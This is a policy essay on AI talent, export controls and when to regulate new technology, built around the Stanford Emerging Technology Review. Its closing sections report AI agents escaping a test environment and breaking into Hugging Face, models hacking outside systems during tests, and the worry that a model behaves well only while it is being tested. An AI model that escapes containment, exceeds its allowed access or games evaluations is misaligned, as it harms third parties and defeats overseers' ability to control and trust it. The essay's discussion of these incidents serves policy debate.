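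False matches of this kind add foreign affiliations, so the true share of home-grown researchers may be higher than 55 percent. But it could instead be lower, because OpenAlex records only affiliations that appear on publications and would miss someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing. The foreword also calls these people "leading AI researchers", although the papers' author lists include data annotators and business staff. Among the 31 people listed as authors on all five papers, half of those with known affiliations had spent time outside China.

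The claim that most researchers with American experience went home calls for even more caution, because the sample consists of people who worked for a Chinese company and so leaves out nearly everyone who moved to the United States and stayed. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, avoided this problem and found that about 77 percent of foreigners who earned American STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in early 2017. DeepSeek shows that China can build a world-class team mostly from people trained in China, but not that the United States usually fails to keep the people it trains.

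More recent data suggest the balance is shifting. The share of top AI researchers who work in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The figures come from Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026.

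The case for immigration reform is therefore more complicated than the Review's chapter suggests. Better visas might have kept some of the 49 people with American experience, but would have done little about the other 111, who had no American employer or university to keep them and may never have wanted to move. Zegart, speaking for herself, accepts much of this. She said in the broadcast that foreign talent "has a vote", and she recommended recruiting from allied countries and treating school mathematics as a matter of national security.

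### Visas and chips since 2025

American policy has mostly moved away from the Review's advice on talent. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities sued, but a federal district judge in Washington upheld the fee that December, and the plaintiffs appealed. Foreign students who graduate in the United States and change their visa status there are generally exempt, so the fee mainly affects universities and firms that recruit from abroad.

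Fewer students are arriving as well. The Institute of International Education's snapshot of autumn 2025 found that new international enrolment had dropped by 17 percent, though total international enrolment fell by only 1 percent because students from earlier years were still enrolled. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2026), in *Brain Freeze*, estimate that a lasting one-third fall in the number of foreign STEM graduates entering the workforce would eventually cost the economy $240 billion to $481 billion a year. Two of the three work at the Institute for Progress, which campaigns for more skilled immigration, and the estimate depends on how much innovation each lost graduate would have produced. The lottery study is a reason to doubt the upper end of that range.

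Washington has also loosened the export controls meant to delay China's progress. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The following month, the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow such sales. The Review argues that the United States should use that delay to invest in talent, but the country is giving up some of the delay without making that investment, and it is tightening restrictions on immigration.

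### How far behind are Chinese models?

By December 2026, the gap between American and Chinese public models was small. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. Moonshot's founder, Zhilin Yang, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before he returned to China.

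A three-month lead is good evidence for the Review's view of diffusion, because Chinese companies came within three months while the United States was restricting their access to the best chips. The technology also spreads well beyond China once a developer releases an open-weight model, since anyone can download it.

Defenders of the controls can reasonably reply that the restrictions had large gaps. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American limits and could legally sell to China until October 2023. Defenders can therefore treat DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten the controls. Ferguson would answer that restrictions on valuable technology always have gaps, and that he struggles to think of a case where containment worked.

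Sources disagree about how much distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, explains the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official describing distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

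If the official is right, Chinese companies are following closely but still need American models to copy, and limits on chips may help keep them from leading. That supports the case for chip controls. But the controls do not stop technology from spreading through distillation, because a developer can learn from a model's answers without owning the hardware that trained it.

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese developers cannot distil a model that they cannot query, so the American lead may be considerably longer than the three-month gap between public models.

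## What does it say about moving too early or too late?

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review calls the problem of timing the Goldilocks challenge. Chapter 11 of the 2026 edition says that innovation that emerges too fast threatens the legitimate interests of the people it might harm and can provoke a public backlash. Innovation that moves too slowly makes a country more likely to lose the technical, economic and security advantages of being first, which is the concern behind the fear of falling behind China.

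Both dangers concern the speed of innovation, not the timing of rules, so any advice on when to regulate has to come from other passages. Early regulation does not necessarily slow innovation, since the same chapter points out that safety and quality standards can speed up the adoption of a new product by building trust in it.

The 2025 Stanford Emerging Technology Review urges policymakers to seek out people who can explain a technology's downsides early in its life, so that risks can be reduced before lock-in, when a technology is so widely used that changing it costs too much. It adds that enthusiasts will almost always dismiss early attention to downsides as premature. The 2026 edition is milder, saying that governments "can" reduce risks by bringing in diverse and even critical views early. Its new section on standards also reports a common concern that standards set too soon may freeze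 one design and keep out better ones.

Together, these passages suggest that governments should listen to critics early but hold off on setting technical details while designs are still competing. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open what a government should do when critics call a technology dangerous and nobody can yet prove them right or wrong.

The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could change it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

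The Review mostly recommends better foresight, in which Collingridge had little faith. A panel assessing the motor car in 1905 could have predicted crashes, but could hardly have predicted suburbs built around commuting. He advised governments to prefer decisions that reveal mistakes quickly and are easy to reverse.

### Concorde and genetically modified food

The Review gives Concorde, the supersonic airliner, as an example of the backlash that can follow when innovation moves too fast, and says noise and cost led to the aircraft's retirement. But Concorde is mainly an example of a product that cost too much to run, a problem the Review covers elsewhere under economic viability. Only fourteen entered airline service, and they burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets. Concorde flew for 27 years and retired in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000, a slump in air travel and rising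 maintenance bills.

Noise did matter, but Concorde is better evidence about early rules that outlast the reasons for them than about innovation that moves too fast. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so it applied even to quieter supersonic aircraft. It was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it and write a noise standard instead.

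Genetically modified food fits the Review's argument better, though not perfectly. In 1996 British supermarkets began selling a cheap, clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes, and it sold well at first. Later that year, modified American soya arrived in Europe mixed with the ordinary kind, so shoppers could not tell whether they were eating it. The British government had just admitted a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human illness, and trust in food regulators was low. By the end of the decade supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own products.

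In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no evidence that genetically modified foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. A defender of the Review could still say that companies moved too fast for public consent, even if not for safety. In that case the remedy would have been labelling and consumer choice, and slower research would not have helped.

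### QWERTY and early standards

The Review's main example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The 2026 edition refers to "well-documented evidence" that other layouts are significantly easier to learn and faster to type on, and says QWERTY survives because switching seems too costly. The economist Paul David made this story famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged it in 1990. *The Fable of the Keys* re-examined the evidence for QWERTY's main rival, the Dvorak layout. A wartime US Navy study had reported large gains from Dvorak, but Liebowitz and Margolis found its comparisons flawed and noted that August Dvorak, who held the patent, was a Navy expert on such studies. A 1956 government experiment found that retraining typists on Dvorak had no advantage over giving them more practice on QWERTY. Later research put Dvorak's speed advantage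 at only a few percent. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if the gains had been large, employers with many typists would have paid for the retraining.

David replied that history can determine which standard wins even if the loser was not much better. The layout dates from mechanical typewriters of the 1870s, yet people use it on phones that have no moving keys. His argument is a fair defence of the idea of lock-in, but it doesn't support the Review's stronger claim that QWERTY is significantly worse. A loss of only a few percent would not have justified much intervention at any stage.

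QWERTY also provides little evidence about governments, because no public body imposed it. The Review's other examples suggest that early standards can help. Europe adopted the GSM standard for mobile phones early, and the chapter credits this with rapid deployment and a period of European leadership in telecoms. In home video, by contrast, VHS and Betamax competed for years until the market chose VHS, and people who had bought Betamax machines lost their investment.

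### Frontier bias

Frontier bias draws attention away from older inventions and, according to the 2025 edition, leads people to overestimate the benefits of new technology, at least in the short term. The Review's team has seen this bias itself, since most requests for briefings concern whatever is newest. Yet cheap commercial drones have had a large effect on the war in Ukraine, and about 75 million AK-47 rifles, a deliberately simple design, are in use around the world.

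The bias can lead officials to write rules for uses that are still years away, or to neglect an older technology that is already doing harm. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, gives a good example, though it doesn't use the term. Before the 2024 American elections, many people feared deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI. Deepfakes proved less disruptive than feared, and cruder "cheap fakes" were more common. A law aimed only at AI would have missed most of the deception that year.

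Chapter 11 also offers a rough guide to how much time officials have. Technologies that individuals can buy, such as personal computers and rooftop solar panels, spread quickly, while those that need central planning or billions of dollars, such as nuclear reactors, spread slowly. AI has features of both. Regulators have only a few leading developers to watch, but millions of people can start using a new model within days of its release.

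### A worked example

Whether to act early or wait depends on how likely the harm is, how large it is, and how much innovation a needless rule would prevent. To illustrate with numbers that are not the Review's, suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of 50, in any unit, and an early rule would prevent it. If the harm was never coming, the rule is needless and causes a loss of 4 in innovation. The expected loss is 5 from waiting (10 percent of 50) and 3.6 from acting early (90 percent of 4), so acting early is better. If the chance of harm is only 5 percent, the expected loss is 2.5 from waiting and 3.8 from acting early, so waiting is better. The two options break even at about 7.4 percent.

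The answer also changes with other assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance of harm | 3.6 | 5 |
| 5 percent chance of harm | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 percent, but a later rule could still prevent half the harm | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 percent, but the early rule prevents only half the harm | 6.1 | 5 |
| 5 percent, but a needless rule is easy to repeal and costs only 2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

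The third row shows the case without lock-in, where waiting is attractive because a government can still act later. The last row illustrates Collingridge's advice that a rule that is easy to undo can be worth adopting even when the harm is unlikely. Someone who worries more about falling behind China might put the loss from a needless rule at 10 instead of 4. Waiting would then be better even at a 10 percent risk, with an expected loss of 5 compared with 9 for adopting the rule.

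The Review gives none of these estimates for any of its ten technologies, so two officials could accept everything it says about the Goldilocks challenge and still reach opposite decisions.

### AI rules in the 2026 edition and since

The Review's AI chapter covers regulation up to about September 2025. President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety and issued one intended to remove barriers to innovation. Several states had gone further than the federal government. Colorado required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to prevent discrimination, Texas banned AI systems meant to manipulate behaviour, and California had more than fifteen AI bills, including one on the disclosure of training data.

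The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses, such as predicting whether a person will commit a crime from a data profile alone. It also places duties on high-risk systems and on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The chapter reports that supporters of regulation by American states see a "policy laboratory", while critics see a patchwork that hampers trade between states. The chapter doesn't say which side is right, or whether any of these rules came too early.

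The federal government has since tried to limit the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California went on to implement SB 53, passed in September 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

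The main duties for high-risk systems under Europe's AI Act were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. Supporters of waiting can say that Europe legislated before it knew how to apply its own rules, while supporters of early action can answer that the deadline forced people to start work on the standards.

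### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described it as the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Toner (2026) wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still do not know how to prevent one. Rowe (2026) reported in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* that OpenAI said it expected these attacks to become more common.

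The incident offers some support for both acting early and waiting. If insiders saw it coming, ignorance was a poor excuse for having no safeguards. But the Review's AI chapter, written about ten months earlier, describes agents mainly as unreliable because they forget things, drift from their goals and get stuck in loops, so a legislature that relied on it would probably have written rules for a different problem.

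The case for early rules now concerns what happens before a model's release. The break-in took place during testing, so a rule covering only public products would have applied too late. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky private uses of advanced models. The government still gets involved when there are no rules. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that after the break-in the White House worked with companies on undisclosed safety measures, and that lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

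Amy Zegart, one of the Review's co-chairs, favours independent testing of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. She discussed the reasons for such testing, and what the break-in implies about concentrated corporate power, in an October 2026 podcast, according to *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026). This is her own view. The Review's AI chapter does not call for such testing, and it treats finding valid ways to measure models' abilities and risks as an open research problem.

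Jake Taylor, who set up the federal government's centre for AI standards and now runs an AI company, makes a similar proposal. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, standardised tests because the ability to build powerful systems is growing faster than the ability to check them. Taylor points out that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all hacked outside systems during tests.

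But the value of testing depends on how good the tests are. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the evaluators. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who founded an institute for AI auditing, worries about a "Volkswagen problem". An AI model might behave well only while being tested, just as Volkswagen's diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. In an interview listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, Brundage argues for auditing whole companies instead of individual models. If tests catch only half the danger, the situation resembles the fourth row of the table, where waiting is the better choice.

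People can worry about AI and still favour waiting. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, calls himself a regulation sceptic but has concerns about where AI is heading. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that his big concern is locking in "some suboptimal dynamic" and so bringing about the future people want to avoid. The Review offers some support for this worry, warning that dominant firms may shape standards to favour their own technology and raise their rivals' costs. A costly testing regime could have the same effect.

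Lawsuits make it possible to postpone detailed rules and still hold developers responsible for their mistakes. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). A court can judge a company's conduct on the available facts, without predicting how the technology will develop. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and no payment can make up for a large enough disaster.

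Incident reports, like those SB 53 requires, come closest to Collingridge's advice. They cost little, a legislature can easily change the requirements, and they give later rule-makers evidence that the Review lacked in 2025. But they cannot stop an attack already under way. Anyone who thinks the next attack could be far more destructive has reason to want binding limits now on how companies test their agents, even if some later prove unnecessary.
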